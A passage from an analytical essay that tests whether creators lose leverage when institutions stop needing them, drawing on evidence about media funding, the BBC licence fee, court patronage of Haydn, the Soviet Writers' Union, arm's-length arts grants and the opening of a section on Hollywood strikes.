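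Studies of smaller places also suggest that existing arrangements matter. *Avoiding a natural resource curse* examined 1,078 Colombian municipalities from 2006 to 2017 and found that resource-producing municipalities with more efficient administrations made more effort to collect taxes. Paler studied aid to 212 villages in Aceh, an Indonesian province recovering from a separatist war. Former fighters were more likely to take the aid for themselves where they were strong and on bad terms with civilians. Contrary to her expectation, larger grants did not leave civilians in those villages with fewer economic benefits or more social tension.

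Other conditions may matter as much as the age of a country's institutions. Haber and Menaldo cite Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who argue that oil is good for democracy when private companies own the industry. They also cite Thad Dunning, who argues that in very unequal countries resource wealth can make the rich less afraid of democracy, roughly because a government with its own income has less need to tax them. Independence from taxpayers can let a ruler ignore the public, but in a very unequal country it might also persuade the elite to let the public vote.

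If institutions do decide the outcome, the protections creators have before a platform can replace them matter. Musicians may have a contract that limits generated tracks only because a service once feared a walkout. Like the Kuwaiti merchants' influence, that limit could disappear at the next negotiation. A right in copyright law would be closer to the Norwegian case, because musicians would keep it even if a particular service stopped needing them. It could still be weaker than a constitutional right, since companies can lobby the legislature to amend it.

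### From taxpayers to musicians

The evidence from states is therefore good enough to take the theory seriously, but not to treat it as a law. The bigger problem for the analogy is that Ross, Martínez and Paler all study governments and the people who might pay them, not people who supply work to a firm. On a cultural platform the audience pays, so if these results carry over at all, they apply most directly to subscribers. They suggest that people who pay for a service may watch it more closely than people who get it free, which supports the critics who say that the audience are the real taxpayers.

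Even when applied to creators, most of this research tests a different mechanism from the one the analogy needs. Citizens who pay no tax might demand less, or they might demand as much as before but lose the ability to make the government listen. Paler's and Martin's experiments test the first possibility by measuring, after the money has changed hands, how much people care and whether they will act. Musicians facing replacement would still make demands, but they would lose the ability to make cultural institutions listen.

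Early modern Europe is closer to the musicians' situation, because subjects could withhold taxes through evasion or revolt, as musicians can withhold songs. But this part of the theory relies mainly on historical argument. In Colombia, a town's residents got better schools after the government raised their property valuations, but Martínez doesn't show that they got them by threatening not to pay.

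This objection doesn't affect the bargaining example used to support the analogy, because that example never depended on oil. The creators in it would lose most of their leverage even if Haber and Menaldo are right about every country they studied. But the analogy does lose the support it seemed to get from decades of research on governments. Its defenders can't cite Ross's 113 states as evidence that a music service will neglect its musicians. They need evidence from institutions that stopped needing the people who supplied their work.

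## Does it matter whether advertisers, subscribers or governments pay?

Newspapers and broadcasters have at various times drawn their money from political parties, advertisers, readers, governments and compulsory licence fees. Each change of funder lets researchers test the idea behind the rentier analogy, that an organisation responds to the people whose money it needs. The test is incomplete because nearly all these organisations kept employing reporters and programme makers whoever funded them, so researchers can learn more from it about the leverage of audiences than about that of creators.

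### Steiner's channels

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model of how competing radio stations choose what to broadcast, which works equally well for television. Suppose that of 100 viewers, 70 will watch only quizzes, 20 only dramas and 10 only operas. Channels that show the same kind of programme split its viewers equally, and advertisers pay the same for every viewer.

Suppose 70 viewers will watch only quizzes, 20 only drama and 10 only opera. Three rival channels will all show quizzes, because each gets about 23 viewers and would get only 20 by switching to drama. The other 30 viewers have nothing to watch. A fourth channel would get 20 viewers from drama but only 17.5 from another quiz, so it shows drama. The next three channels show quizzes. The eighth is the first with no reason to avoid opera, since it would get 10 viewers whatever it showed.

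A company that owned all three of the original channels would instead show one programme of each kind and reach all 100 people, because a second quiz would only take viewers from its first. Monopoly can therefore serve minorities better than competition does, but only if the drama and opera fans refuse to watch anything else. If they would watch a quiz when nothing better was on, the monopolist could show only quizzes and still reach everyone.

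Direct payment also changes the outcome because, unlike advertising revenue, subscription revenue can depend on how much viewers care as well as how many there are. If drama fans would pay 3 each and quiz fans only 1, a channel could earn 60 from drama. Three quiz channels would share at most 70, or about 23 each, so one of them would switch to drama.

But charging viewers shuts some of them out. The drama fans might pay 3 on average because ten of them would pay 5 and the other ten only 1. The channel would then earn 50 by charging 5 and 20 by charging 1, so it charges 5. Half the drama fans go without, although letting them watch would cost the channel nothing. Some of those excluded may love drama but have little money.

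Steiner's model has no creators in it, yet it already produces channels that ignore a large part of their audience.

### How advertising freed newspapers from parties

For much of the nineteenth century, American newspapers often served as publicity for the politicians who funded them. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) report in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* that the share of city dailies independent of the parties rose from 11 per cent in 1870 to 62 per cent in 1920. A paper can call itself independent and still lean to one side, so Gentzkow and colleagues also compared coverage of two corruption scandals. In the Crédit Mobilier affair of the early 1870s, congressmen had received cheap shares in a railway construction company. In the Teapot Dome affair of the 1920s, a cabinet member had taken bribes to lease out government oil fields. Newspapers covered Teapot Dome with much less bias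 and charged language.

Gentzkow and colleagues attribute the change to new technology, which made newspapers larger businesses and increased competition between them. Suppose a party offers a paper $2,000 a year for its support, but taking sides would drive away 30% of its readers and the advertising revenue they bring. If the paper earns $5,000 from adverts, it would lose $1,500, so it gains by accepting. Once adverts bring in $10,000, it would lose $3,000, which is more than the party is offering.

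Advertising gave newspapers an income that political parties didn't control, much as oil gives a ruler an income that his subjects don't control. But a paper could earn this income only by keeping its readers, so advertising freed it from the party and made it more dependent on its readers.

Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, compared different places in the 1880s and found that those with higher advertising revenues were more likely to have independent newspapers. A prosperous town might have had both for some other reason, so she also used local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution to estimate the effect of advertising revenue. A town that restricts posters sends some advertisers to the newspapers, presumably without meaning to affect the papers' politics. Estimates based on these rules gave similar results, but they would be misleading if the towns with such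 rules were unusual in other ways. For instance, reform-minded voters might have disliked both billboards and party bosses.

Advertising doesn't free the press everywhere. Petrova acknowledges that powerful politicians can respond by sponsoring partisan papers. In another paper, Petrova points out that the media have stayed unfree in many countries, although advertising revenues have risen and production costs have fallen over the past century. In the example above, a party with $4,000 could still buy the richer newspaper.

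### When the advertiser is in the news

An advertiser may also want to influence what a newspaper reports about it. In Argentina, officials long had wide discretion over which newspapers received government advertising. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) measured how much of their front pages the country's four main papers gave to government corruption between 1998 and 2007, and compared this with what the government was spending on adverts in each paper.

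When monthly advertising spending was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied, coverage of the scandals was lower by 0.23 of a front page per month. That is roughly one front page every four months, or 18 per cent of a standard deviation in coverage. Di Tella and Franceschelli's earlier working paper estimated a larger drop of 0.31 of a front page for 260,000 pesos of extra advertising, at 2000 values, when a peso was worth a dollar.

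This is a correlation, and officials may have rewarded newspapers that had already gone silent. The working paper's estimates account for lasting differences between newspapers and for each newspaper's relations with each president, but they can't show whether the money or the silence came first. The order may not matter much to readers, because an editor who expects a reward for silence has a reason to stay silent.

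Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, adds that papers getting more government money published fewer corruption scoops of their own and picked up fewer of their rivals'. The papers may have reported some of these stories on inside pages, which the study didn't examine. Coverage in the two larger papers, *Clarín* and *La Nación*, varied less with the money than coverage in the smaller ones. This would fit Petrova's argument if government adverts made up a smaller part of the larger papers' income.

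Courts can limit this kind of pressure. The province of Neuquén withdrew its advertising from the newspaper *Río Negro* after the paper reported on a bribery scandal, and in 2007 Argentina's Supreme Court ruled against the province.

Private companies can exert similar pressure. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examines how American newspapers covered car safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. The researchers chose recalls because car makers would prefer that the news go unnoticed, while their customers need to know about the defect. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years.

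The difference was greatest for the more severe recalls, when readers had most to lose. Lack of interest among readers is an unlikely explanation, because car makers probably advertise most where they sell most cars, and readers there should want the news more than readers elsewhere. Beattie and colleagues also found some evidence that reduced coverage led to more road deaths, but they call it only suggestive.

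Competition for readers reduced the bias, but competition from online platforms for advertising made it worse. If a hundred firms each supply 1 per cent of a newspaper's advertising revenue, none of them can do the paper much harm by leaving. If ninety of them move their adverts online, each of the remaining ten supplies a tenth of what is left. Advertising now matters less to the paper in total, but a car maker among those ten supplies ten times as large a share of it as before. A payer's leverage depends on how much it can take away by itself, and a single TikTok video maker has little leverage for the same reason.

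Both studies are about how newspapers cover the organisations that pay them. They don't show that advertisers change what a paper prints about schools or football.

### Readers who pay

Subscribers have no reason to want a recall hushed up, so a newspaper funded only by subscriptions should have less of this bias. This is hard to check because most newspapers have taken money from both readers and advertisers.

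French state television began to carry advertising in 1968, and national newspapers lost more advertising to it than local ones did. Compared with local papers, they then published less of the journalism that takes the most work, and they lowered their subscription prices. Their readers also became less educated and less affluent on average. Losing advertising didn't make these papers do more for their subscribers. They had been able to afford good reporting partly because it attracted readers whose attention they could sell to advertisers, and it brought in less money once advertisers paid less for that attention.

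The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that only 18 per cent of people across 20 richer countries paid for news online. The share was 42 per cent in Norway and 20 per cent in the United States. Charging can also change who reads a newspaper. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found in 2013 that visits to some American local newspapers' websites fell by about half once the sites began to charge, and by more among young people. A newspaper that relies on subscribers has little commercial reason to explain how to apply for housing benefit if hardly any of them will ever need it.

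Audiences also influence a paper's politics. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro counted phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", in more than 400 American dailies. *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) reported that the papers' language tended to match their readers' politics, and that who owned them explained far less. These papers sold adverts as well as copies, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of subscriptions. But a paper can lose years of payments when an angry subscriber cancels, and only a few advert views when an angry visitor leaves a free site, so subscriptions may give readers' opinions more influence.

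Subscribers can react strongly to a newspaper's decisions. In October 2024, Jeff Bezos, the owner of *The Washington Post*, decided that the paper would not endorse a presidential candidate, after its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. NPR reported that more than 250,000 people, about a tenth of the paper's digital subscribers, cancelled within days. The *Post* kept to its decision. Bezos's fortune comes mainly from Amazon, so he could bear the loss more easily than an owner who depended on the newspaper for income.

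Subscribers could use the same power against a paper that printed accurate news they disliked. An editor who fears cancellations has some reason to avoid printing a true story that would upset most of her readers, just as an editor who fears losing a car maker's advertising has reason to avoid reporting a recall.

### Public broadcasting and the politicians who fund it

A public broadcaster can show operas to a small audience because everybody pays for it. But a government usually decides how much everybody pays, and the broadcaster reports on that government in its news.

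Some countries try to limit this power by fixing funding for several years at a time or having an independent body calculate it. In Germany, a commission of experts works out how much the public broadcasters need, and the sixteen states have to approve the household fee. In 2020 one state, Saxony-Anhalt, blocked a rise of 86 cents a month. The broadcasters went to the Constitutional Court, which put the rise into effect the following year. When the states failed to adopt the next recommended increase, due in January 2025, the broadcasters went to court again.

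The United States had weaker protection. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which Congress created in 1967, passed federal money to local radio and television stations. The law barred federal officials from controlling programmes, and Congress normally approved the money two years ahead, so that legislators angry about a documentary couldn't cut off funds at once. But in May 2025 President Trump accused NPR and PBS, the best-known national suppliers of public radio and television programmes, of bias and ordered an end to their federal funding. In July Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. The corporation began to close in August, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

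The damage depended on how much each organisation had relied on the money. NPR had received about 1 per cent of its budget directly from federal sources, but some rural stations had received more than half of theirs. PBS cut its budget by about a fifth. Arkansas's public television network decided to leave PBS because it could no longer afford the membership dues. Some stations have raised more from donors, which is easier in a rich city than in a small Alaskan town. A station that replaces federal money with donations also has to please its donors, though it may take years to see whether its programmes change.

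Comparisons between countries favour public funding. In a study published in 2009, James Curran and three co-authors tested people's knowledge of the news in Britain, Denmark, Finland and the United States. Danes and Finns, whose television was mostly public or subject to public-service rules, knew more about politics and world affairs than Americans. The difference in knowledge between more and less educated people was also smaller in those two countries. In 2021 Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard compared 33 countries and found that strong democracies tended to have public media with generous, secure funding and legally protected independence.

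Neither comparison shows that the funding caused the difference. Politicians who accept losing elections may also be more willing to pay for a broadcaster that criticises them, and Nordic schools may explain part of what Danes and Finns know. Ross's comparison of countries with and without oil has the same weakness.

### The BBC's licence fee

Britain is deciding how to fund the BBC after its current charter expires at the end of 2027. A household needs a television licence, which costs £180 a year, to watch live television on any channel or use the BBC's streaming service, iPlayer, but not to watch films on demand on Netflix. informitv's *Plans for future funding of the BBC* (2026) reports that the number of licensed households fell by 2.4 million from its peak in 2017, to 23.3 million in March 2026. The fee provides about 65 per cent of the BBC's funding. The BBC estimates that 94 per cent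 of homes use its services but only 80 per cent pay, according to London Business News' *BBC faces damning funding crisis as MPs warn of ‘managed decline’*.

The BBC licence fee is partly a tax and partly a subscription, because a household can legally stop paying if it gives up live television and iPlayer. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that income from the fee fell by 26 per cent in real terms, or £1.3 billion a year, between 2016–17 and 2025–26. Matt Brittin, the BBC's director-general, told a committee of MPs that the falling number of paying households accounted for only around 40 per cent of the decline. Libnanews' *BBC fee* lists two other causes that the audit office gave, a two-year freeze in the fee, which ministers imposed, and a change to the exemption for people over 75. Government decisions may therefore have reduced the BBC's income as much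 as the loss of paying households did.

The government changed its mind about alternatives to the BBC licence fee during 2026. In July the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, ruled out a levy on every household, funding from general taxation and a tax on streaming companies, but was still considering extending the licence to people who watch only on demand (Beyond the Vote, *Committee oral evidence*, 2026). In late November *The Sunday Times* reported a proposal to charge users of Netflix, Disney+ and similar services. YouTube would be exempt, partly because people generally watch it free, and so would social media (Hibbs, *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*, 2026).

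London Business News' *Labour's BBC rescue plan* reports that more than a million people signed a petition against the idea and the US State Department objected that it could discriminate against American companies. LBC's *Burnham 'considering £30 cut to BBC licence fee'* repeats a report that ministers then discussed cutting the fee to £150 to make the extension more popular. By 3 December the household levy was under discussion again, according to Timson's *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, says he hasn't decided. The government expects to publish its plans before Christmas, Wingate reports in *Kremlin would welcome weakened BBC, No 10 says amid funding debate*.

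These options would give viewers different amounts of leverage. Under the present rules, someone who dislikes the BBC's news can stop paying if she also gives up live television. If the licence covered streaming, she would have to cancel Netflix too. Under a household levy she couldn't stop paying at all. The levy would be a tax on her, but for the BBC it would resemble oil revenue in one way, because the money would arrive whether or not she was satisfied.

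The BBC would still depend on whoever set the levy. In a submission to the government quoted in informitv's *BBC response to charter review* (2026), the corporation argues that universal funding is vital to protect its independence. Such funding would protect the BBC if it lost viewers, and perhaps spare it from having to chase large audiences, but it wouldn't protect the BBC from ministers. The Czech governing coalition wants to replace its licence fees with money from the state budget, according to Lupa.cz's *Británie zvažuje televizní poplatky i pro diváky Netflixu*. A government that can revise a broadcaster's income every year has many more opportunities to threaten it than one that sets that income once a decade.

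Even a review once a decade can give politicians leverage. The MPs' committee said in October that reviewing the BBC's existence every ten years "creates an avoidable opportunity for political interference". The British Academy (2026), Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, told the committee that renewing the charter politicises the licence-fee settlement. The MPs recommended a permanent charter and, according to UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), an end to political appointments to the BBC's board. Both changes would help, but a permanent charter wouldn't by itself prevent another freeze in the fee. Germany's system deals with this more directly, because a court can overrule politicians who withhold the money.

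Advertising could give the BBC an income that ministers don't set. The British Academy opposes this because the BBC would take advertisers from other channels and newspapers. If the findings about car recalls apply more widely, those newspapers might become more afraid of offending their remaining advertisers.

### Which money resembles oil, and for whom

An organisation has to keep the people who could withhold its funding reasonably satisfied, so their money works like taxes. The same money can also work like oil revenue, by reducing the organisation's need to satisfy everybody else. The table applies this distinction to the main ways of paying for media.

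| Source of money | Who gains leverage | Whom it helps the organisation to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Party subsidies, or government adverts placed at officials' discretion | The party or the officials | Readers who want news that embarrasses them |
| Adverts from many small firms | The audience, especially people advertisers want to reach | Political parties, and viewers with unusual tastes |
| Adverts from a few large firms | Those firms | Readers who need news about them |
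| Subscriptions | People who pay | People who can't or won't pay |
| A compulsory household levy | The politicians who set it | Individual viewers |
| An owner's outside fortune | The owner | Subscribers and advertisers |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. The studies of recalls and of Argentina measured coverage directly, while the subscription row relies more on reasoning like Steiner's than on tests. The effect in Argentina was modest, though, and newspapers there kept printing corruption stories.

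The table doesn't include creators, which supports the critics who say that the audience plays the taxpayers' role in the analogy. The newspapers that played down recalls employed reporters, so needing creators didn't by itself protect readers from advertisers' influence. Some of those reporters may have limited that influence, as *Los Angeles Times* journalists tried to do when they protested about the Staples Center magazine, but the studies had no newspapers without reporters for comparison.

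Defenders of the analogy have a better argument about costs. A party that couldn't outbid a nineteenth-century newspaper's advertisers could still start its own paper, but it had to pay writers. If AI does most of the writing, the $2,000 that couldn't buy an existing paper's support might be enough to run a new one. Its owners wouldn't need reporters, and they wouldn't need readers' money either as long as the party kept paying.

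## Courts, patrons and states that paid for culture without needing an audience

Princes, governments and foundations have often paid for culture that didn't have to sell. The rentier analogy suggests that such culture will serve whoever pays for it. But a funder who doesn't need ticket sales can also pay for work that few people would buy, which might give artists more freedom.

### Music for a prince

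The Esterházys, who employed Haydn, owned estates across central Europe and spent part of the income from them on music. Prince Nicolaus, who reigned from 1762 to 1790, kept an orchestra for his own household and played the baryton, a kind of viola da gamba.

Landon (1983), in *Haydn and Eighteenth-Century Patronage in Austria and Hungary*, cites the flautist Franz Sigl's 1761 contract as typical. Sigl had to report for orders twice a day, play during the prince's meals if asked, and join the wind band when the prince's grenadiers paraded. He needed permission to play at balls, in theatres or for other noble families. He received a uniform and 240 gulden a year, while a mason working 300 days at the local daily rate would have earned 135.

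According to Landon, these musicians ranked as officers, not as servants as is commonly thought, and the single ones ate in the officers' mess. Haydn received 400 gulden a year in cash and goods worth another 182, which made him much better off than Mozart's father in Salzburg. But anything beyond the contract depended on the prince's goodwill. In 1764 Nicolaus refused the musicians free medicine because he thought he paid them enough to buy their own. Joseph Dietzl, a tenor and schoolmaster, was about to lose his place in the church music but kept it after Haydn spoke up for him. After Dietzl died, his widow, who had borne 24 children and was in debt and losing her sight, petitioned for a pension and was refused.

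Haydn's agreement, which J. Cuthbert Hadden's biography reproduces in *Chapter III. Eisenstadt*, required him to compose whatever the prince commanded. He couldn't give copies to outsiders or compose for anyone else without permission. In 1765 Nicolaus reprimanded him and told him to write more, especially for the baryton. Haydn went on to write more than 120 trios for the instrument, which hardly anybody but Nicolaus played.

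Haydn's trios support the view that the patron's money bought music for the patron, but his symphonies from the same years are better evidence for the opposite view. He later told his biographer Georg August Griesinger that the prince had been content with all his work, that having an orchestra let him experiment and hear what succeeded, and that isolation had forced him to become original. Haydn was old and famous when he said this, and he had been lucky to have an employer who liked his music. Still, a composer who depended on ticket sales would have taken a larger risk with each unusual symphony.

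This freedom ended when Prince Nicolaus died in 1790 and his successor, Anton, dismissed most of the orchestra. The musicians had played superbly for decades, but no public was paying to hear them, so they had nobody else to appeal to.

A court musician's best protection was that other courts wanted musicians too. After the Thirty Years War, Germany had about 300 principalities, and Thuringia alone had 22 courts when Bach grew up there. In *The Role of Competition in the Rise of Baroque and Renaissance Music*, Vaubel (2005) calculated that famous baroque composers stayed with each court for an average of about 7 years if they were German and 8 if they were Italian, compared with 31 in France, where a single royal court dominated. The sample included only five Germans, ten Italians and three Frenchmen, so one unusual career could change these averages considerably. Some musicians were also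 not free to leave when they liked. In 1717 the Duke of Weimar locked Bach up for nearly four weeks because he had pressed too hard to be released from the duke's service.

Vaubel also argues that princes welcomed new music as a way to outdo their rivals. If so, other princes were a kind of audience, and they could be demanding even though they didn't pay for the music.

### When composers began to sell to the public

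Haydn's new contract of 1779 still required him to perform any music wherever and whenever the prince pleased (Weeks, 2013, *… 1 pig, firewood, and forage for two horses*), but it no longer stopped him from composing for others. He began selling works to publishers in several countries. After the dismissals of 1790 he went to London, where by his own account a single concert in 1795 earned him 4,000 gulden, ten times his annual cash salary of 1761.

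The symphonies Haydn wrote for London are among his most admired, so writing for a paying public doesn't seem to have hurt his work. He also kept working for his patrons. From 1796 to 1802 he composed a mass each year for the name day of an Esterházy princess, as Lamkin notes in a history of the family's musicians. In 1796 he also signed a publishing contract, which the British Library holds as *Contract between Joseph Haydn and Frederick Augustus Hyde*.

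Scherer (2001), in *The Evolution of Free-Lance Music Composition, 1650–1900*, traced the same change through the careers of 645 composers. He separately examined those who completed fewer than two operas, because opera had been a commercial business in Italy since the seventeenth century. Only 7 of the 94 born between 1650 and 1699 did a substantial amount of freelance composing, compared with 50 of the 101 born between 1800 and 1849. Employment at courts and churches declined over the same period.

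Scherer took his names from a 1996 catalogue of recordings, which leaves out forgotten composers. These may well include many who wrote only what a minor prince wanted to hear. He also found no sudden break with patronage. Handel ran his own concerts in London with the help of a £600 royal annuity. Mozart is often described as the first true freelance, and Baumol and Baumol (1994), in *On the economics of musical composition in Mozart's Vienna*, put his income at about 2,500 gulden a year. But Scherer points out that 800 of this came from a post with few duties that the emperor had given him.

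King (2001), in *Patronage and Market in the Creation of Opera*, compared the Holy Roman Empire with Italy to see which kind of funding produced better opera. For 1751 to 1790, the evidence strongly favoured opera that patrons paid for over opera that had to make money. But King concluded from Italy between 1810 and 1840 that this doesn't hold in general. In those years Rossini and Bellini were writing for theatres that needed to fill their seats.

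Italy also offers something close to an experiment. An Italian composer usually sold a new opera for a fixed fee to an impresario, the manager who put on the season. Without copyright, other theatres could then stage it without paying the composer. If the fee was 400, he would earn 400 whether the opera closed within a week or thirty theatres revived it. If copyright brought him 20 for each revival, those thirty revivals would raise his earnings to 1,000, and he would have much more reason to write something that lasted.

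*Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compares Italian states that adopted copyright with states that didn't. The timing of adoption depended on Napoleon's military victories rather than on lobbying by composers. States with copyright then produced significantly more new operas, which were also more popular at the time and stayed in the repertoire longer. Comparing changes within each state removes the effect of lasting differences, such as Milan having La Scala, but French rule may also have affected theatres in other ways.

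This is the best quantitative evidence that composers do better work when they share in what audiences pay. But most of these composers already worked for commercial theatres, and the study compares a fixed fee with a continuing income, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if Prince Nicolaus had sold tickets.

### The Soviet Union of Writers

The Soviet Communist Party announced the Union of Soviet Writers in 1932, and the Union's first congress was held in 1934. In theory, membership fees funded the Union, but the state supplied much of the money. Kassof's *Union of Soviet Writers* describes how the Union's help with housing, medical care and holidays depended on a writer's cooperation with the Party. *The First Congress of Soviet Writers*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, adds foreign delicacies, expensive clothes and country houses to the list of benefits.

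Pay depended on approval as well. Soviet publishers generally paid writers by a book's length and print run, whether or not it sold. A Union official could earn a great deal from novels that sat in warehouses. Meanwhile, readers couldn't find the books they wanted. From 1974, people could exchange 20 kilograms of waste paper for a coupon for a popular title, such as a novel by Alexandre Dumas. The authorities plainly knew what readers liked, but publishers' income didn't depend on supplying it.

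The Union could also end a career by expelling a writer, who could then no longer publish in the country. Only members could make writing their main profession. In 1964 the police arrested the poet Joseph Brodsky, who wasn't a member, as a "social parasite", although he was working and translating. Under Stalin, the Union's leaders had to endorse the arrest or execution of their colleagues.

Ross's account of oil states separates patronage, repression and the prevention of independent groups. The Writers' Union did all three at once. The Party's Central Committee controlled appointments to the Union's leadership and often chose little-known writers, who then disciplined better ones. Kassof says this created an illusion of peer review and weakened writers' solidarity.

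Even so, the Party didn't get everything it wanted from writers. *When literature came under state control* (Gorbatova, 2014) reports that an anonymous leaflet appealed to the foreign guests at the 1934 congress. Isaac Babel, who was publishing very little, told the same congress that he was a master of the genre of silence. Others wrote without expecting to publish. Friends of Anna Akhmatova memorised her poem *Requiem*, about the families of Stalin's prisoners, because it was too dangerous to keep on paper. Mikhail Bulgakov worked on *The Master and Margarita* until he died in 1940, and a censored version reached Soviet readers only in the 1960s.

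After Stalin, people typed out banned works and passed the copies on, a practice called *samizdat*. Boris Pasternak gave *Doctor Zhivago* to an Italian publisher, who released it in Milan in 1957. The Writers' Union expelled him the next year, after he won the Nobel Prize. In 1979 a group of writers compiled an uncensored anthology, *Metropol*, and asked for permission to publish it. The Union expelled two of the younger contributors, and several older ones left in protest.

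Some Soviet evidence supports the view that state money freed artists from the market. Pasternak and Akhmatova made much of their living from translations paid for by the state, and Pasternak's versions of *Hamlet* and Goethe's *Faust* became classics in Russian. Few commercial publishers would have supported so much translated poetry. But translation was the work the two poets could safely do, and the state tried to stop Pasternak's own novel, *Doctor Zhivago*, from being published even abroad.

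Writers fared much worse under the Union than Haydn did under Nicolaus, although neither patron needed sales, so independence from an audience can't by itself explain the difference. Nicolaus mostly wanted music he enjoyed, whereas the Party regarded literature as a weapon that others could turn against it. A dissatisfied musician could also apply to another court, while a Soviet writer had only one possible employer and for most of the period could not emigrate.

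### Grants at arm's length

Modern democracies have tried to pay for art without dictating its content. Under the *arm's-length principle*, politicians decide how much to spend and a separate body decides who gets the money. Britain set up its Arts Council on this principle in 1946. In 1965 the United States created the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH).

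A federal court in Rhode Island set out the American safeguards in its *Summary Judgment Decision* (2025). The law bars officials from controlling how grant recipients run their organisations. Panels of advisers assess applications solely for artistic excellence and merit. As far as practicable, the panels must include people from different places and backgrounds with different artistic views. A national council then makes its own recommendations before the chair of the National Endowment for the Arts decides.

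This gives leverage to other artists and experts, who may not want what audiences or taxpayers want. Private foundations can be even more independent, because many are funded by endowment income and answer to neither customers nor voters. In 1963 the Ford Foundation gave $7.7 million to ballet, most of it to New York City Ballet and its school. Modern dancers complained that the foundation had favoured one style. The grants paid for work that ticket sales wouldn't have covered, but the foundation's officers chose which work to fund.

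German opera houses, which get most of their income from subsidies, give some support to both views. In the decades after the war they staged almost 300 different operas, about 200 of them from the twentieth century. A theatre that depended on ticket sales would probably have staged far fewer. But the modern works took up less than a tenth of the evenings, and Mozart, Verdi and other familiar composers filled most of the rest.

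Arm's-length rules have often failed to keep politicians out. In 1990 the NEA's chair vetoed grants to four performance artists, including Karen Finley, although a panel of experts had recommended them. The same year, Congress told the agency to consider "general standards of decency". The Supreme Court let that instruction stand in 1998, partly because the justices read it as advice. By then Congress had cut the NEA's budget by almost 40 per cent and ended most of its grants to individual artists.

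The dispute returned in 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies not to fund what he called "gender ideology". The NEA first made applicants certify that they would comply. When arts groups sued, it dropped that requirement and planned to have its chair review each application for gender ideology instead. The Rhode Island court ruled in September that this plan violated the First Amendment, and the government appealed.

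In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants it had already awarded, the largest mass termination in its history according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), published by the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued. The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) puts the grants' value at more than $100 million and reports that DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, used ChatGPT to decide which ones to cut.

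In May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that DOGE had no authority to terminate the humanities grants and that it had discriminated against particular viewpoints. KSL's *Judge rules humanities grant terminations by DOGE were unlawful, discriminatory* quotes a passage in which she wrote that scholarly merit was not what had mattered to DOGE.

DOGE used AI to replace judgement about creators' work, while humans still did the work itself. Reversing so many of the expert reviewers' decisions by hand would have taken a large staff, so a chatbot makes it easier for a funder to overrule its experts. The grant recipients regained some protection only because they had legal rights that didn't depend on DOGE needing them, much as Norway's voters had rights that didn't depend on their taxes.

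Those rights have limits. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), McMahon relied on an earlier Supreme Court case for the rule that a government speaking for itself may say what it likes. The ban on favouring some viewpoints applies only when the government has set up a programme to support other people's speech. The American government could therefore commission patriotic paintings openly. Congress could also close both endowments without giving any artist grounds to complain of unequal treatment.

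### Artists the funders still needed

These funders didn't need a paying audience, but they all still needed artists. In 1772 Prince Nicolaus stayed at his summer palace longer than his musicians had expected, and they had left their families behind. Haydn responded with the "Farewell" Symphony, in which the players stop one by one, blow out their candles and leave. According to Haydn's early biographers, the prince took the hint and the court left the next day. Nicolaus could have ignored it, but miserable musicians would have been less useful to him.

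An artist's leverage also depended on how hard he was to replace. Anton Adolph, the court's music copyist, earned 12 gulden a month and had to buy his own ink and candles. In 1763 he sent Nicolaus a list of 3,328 pages of music he had copied since May, and begged for more money. Landon found no sign that he got it. Adolph ran away the next year. The court hired another copyist, who was also earning 12 gulden a month when he petitioned for more in 1769.

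Funders have sometimes needed fewer living artists because they could use the work of dead ones. An opera house that fills nine evenings in ten with older works needs very little from today's composers, and Soviet publishers printed Pushkin and Tolstoy in enormous numbers. These stocks of older work are probably the nearest historical parallel to a platform with a large stock of generated songs. But the opera house still needs singers and an orchestra, who can strike, and the Communist Party still needed living writers for novels about the latest five-year plan.

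None of these funders was independent of both audiences and creators. The Party had to put up with Babel's silence because it couldn't write his stories for him. Nicolaus got symphonies along with his baryton trios because Haydn wrote both. If a machine had produced good trios on request, Nicolaus could have had them without hiring Haydn, and Haydn might never have experimented with the prince's orchestra.

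Artists are not necessarily freer, though, once a patron has no use for them. Haydn might have been, since Nicolaus presumably banned him from outside work to keep the music for himself. But the Soviet state had no use for Brodsky's poems in 1964, and a court still sentenced him to five years of exile and forced labour in the far north. The authorities released him the next year, after protests by writers and others at home and abroad. The state still wanted the work of some protesters, including the composer Dmitri Shostakovich.

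## What the Hollywood and video-game strikes show about creators' leverage

A strike is the closest thing creators have to withholding taxes. Unions can openly threaten a walkout, which Prince Nicolaus's musicians could only hint at by blowing out their candles. American writers, screen actors and video-game performers all went on strike between 2023 and 2025, partly over AI. The writers and screen actors negotiated again in 2026, after AI had improved a great deal, and neither group went on strike.

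### What a strike costs an employer

A strike puts pressure on a studio by making it lose money. Each week, the studio loses the revenue that depends on new work, minus what it earns from finished films, reruns and foreign shows, and minus what it saves on production while nobody is working.

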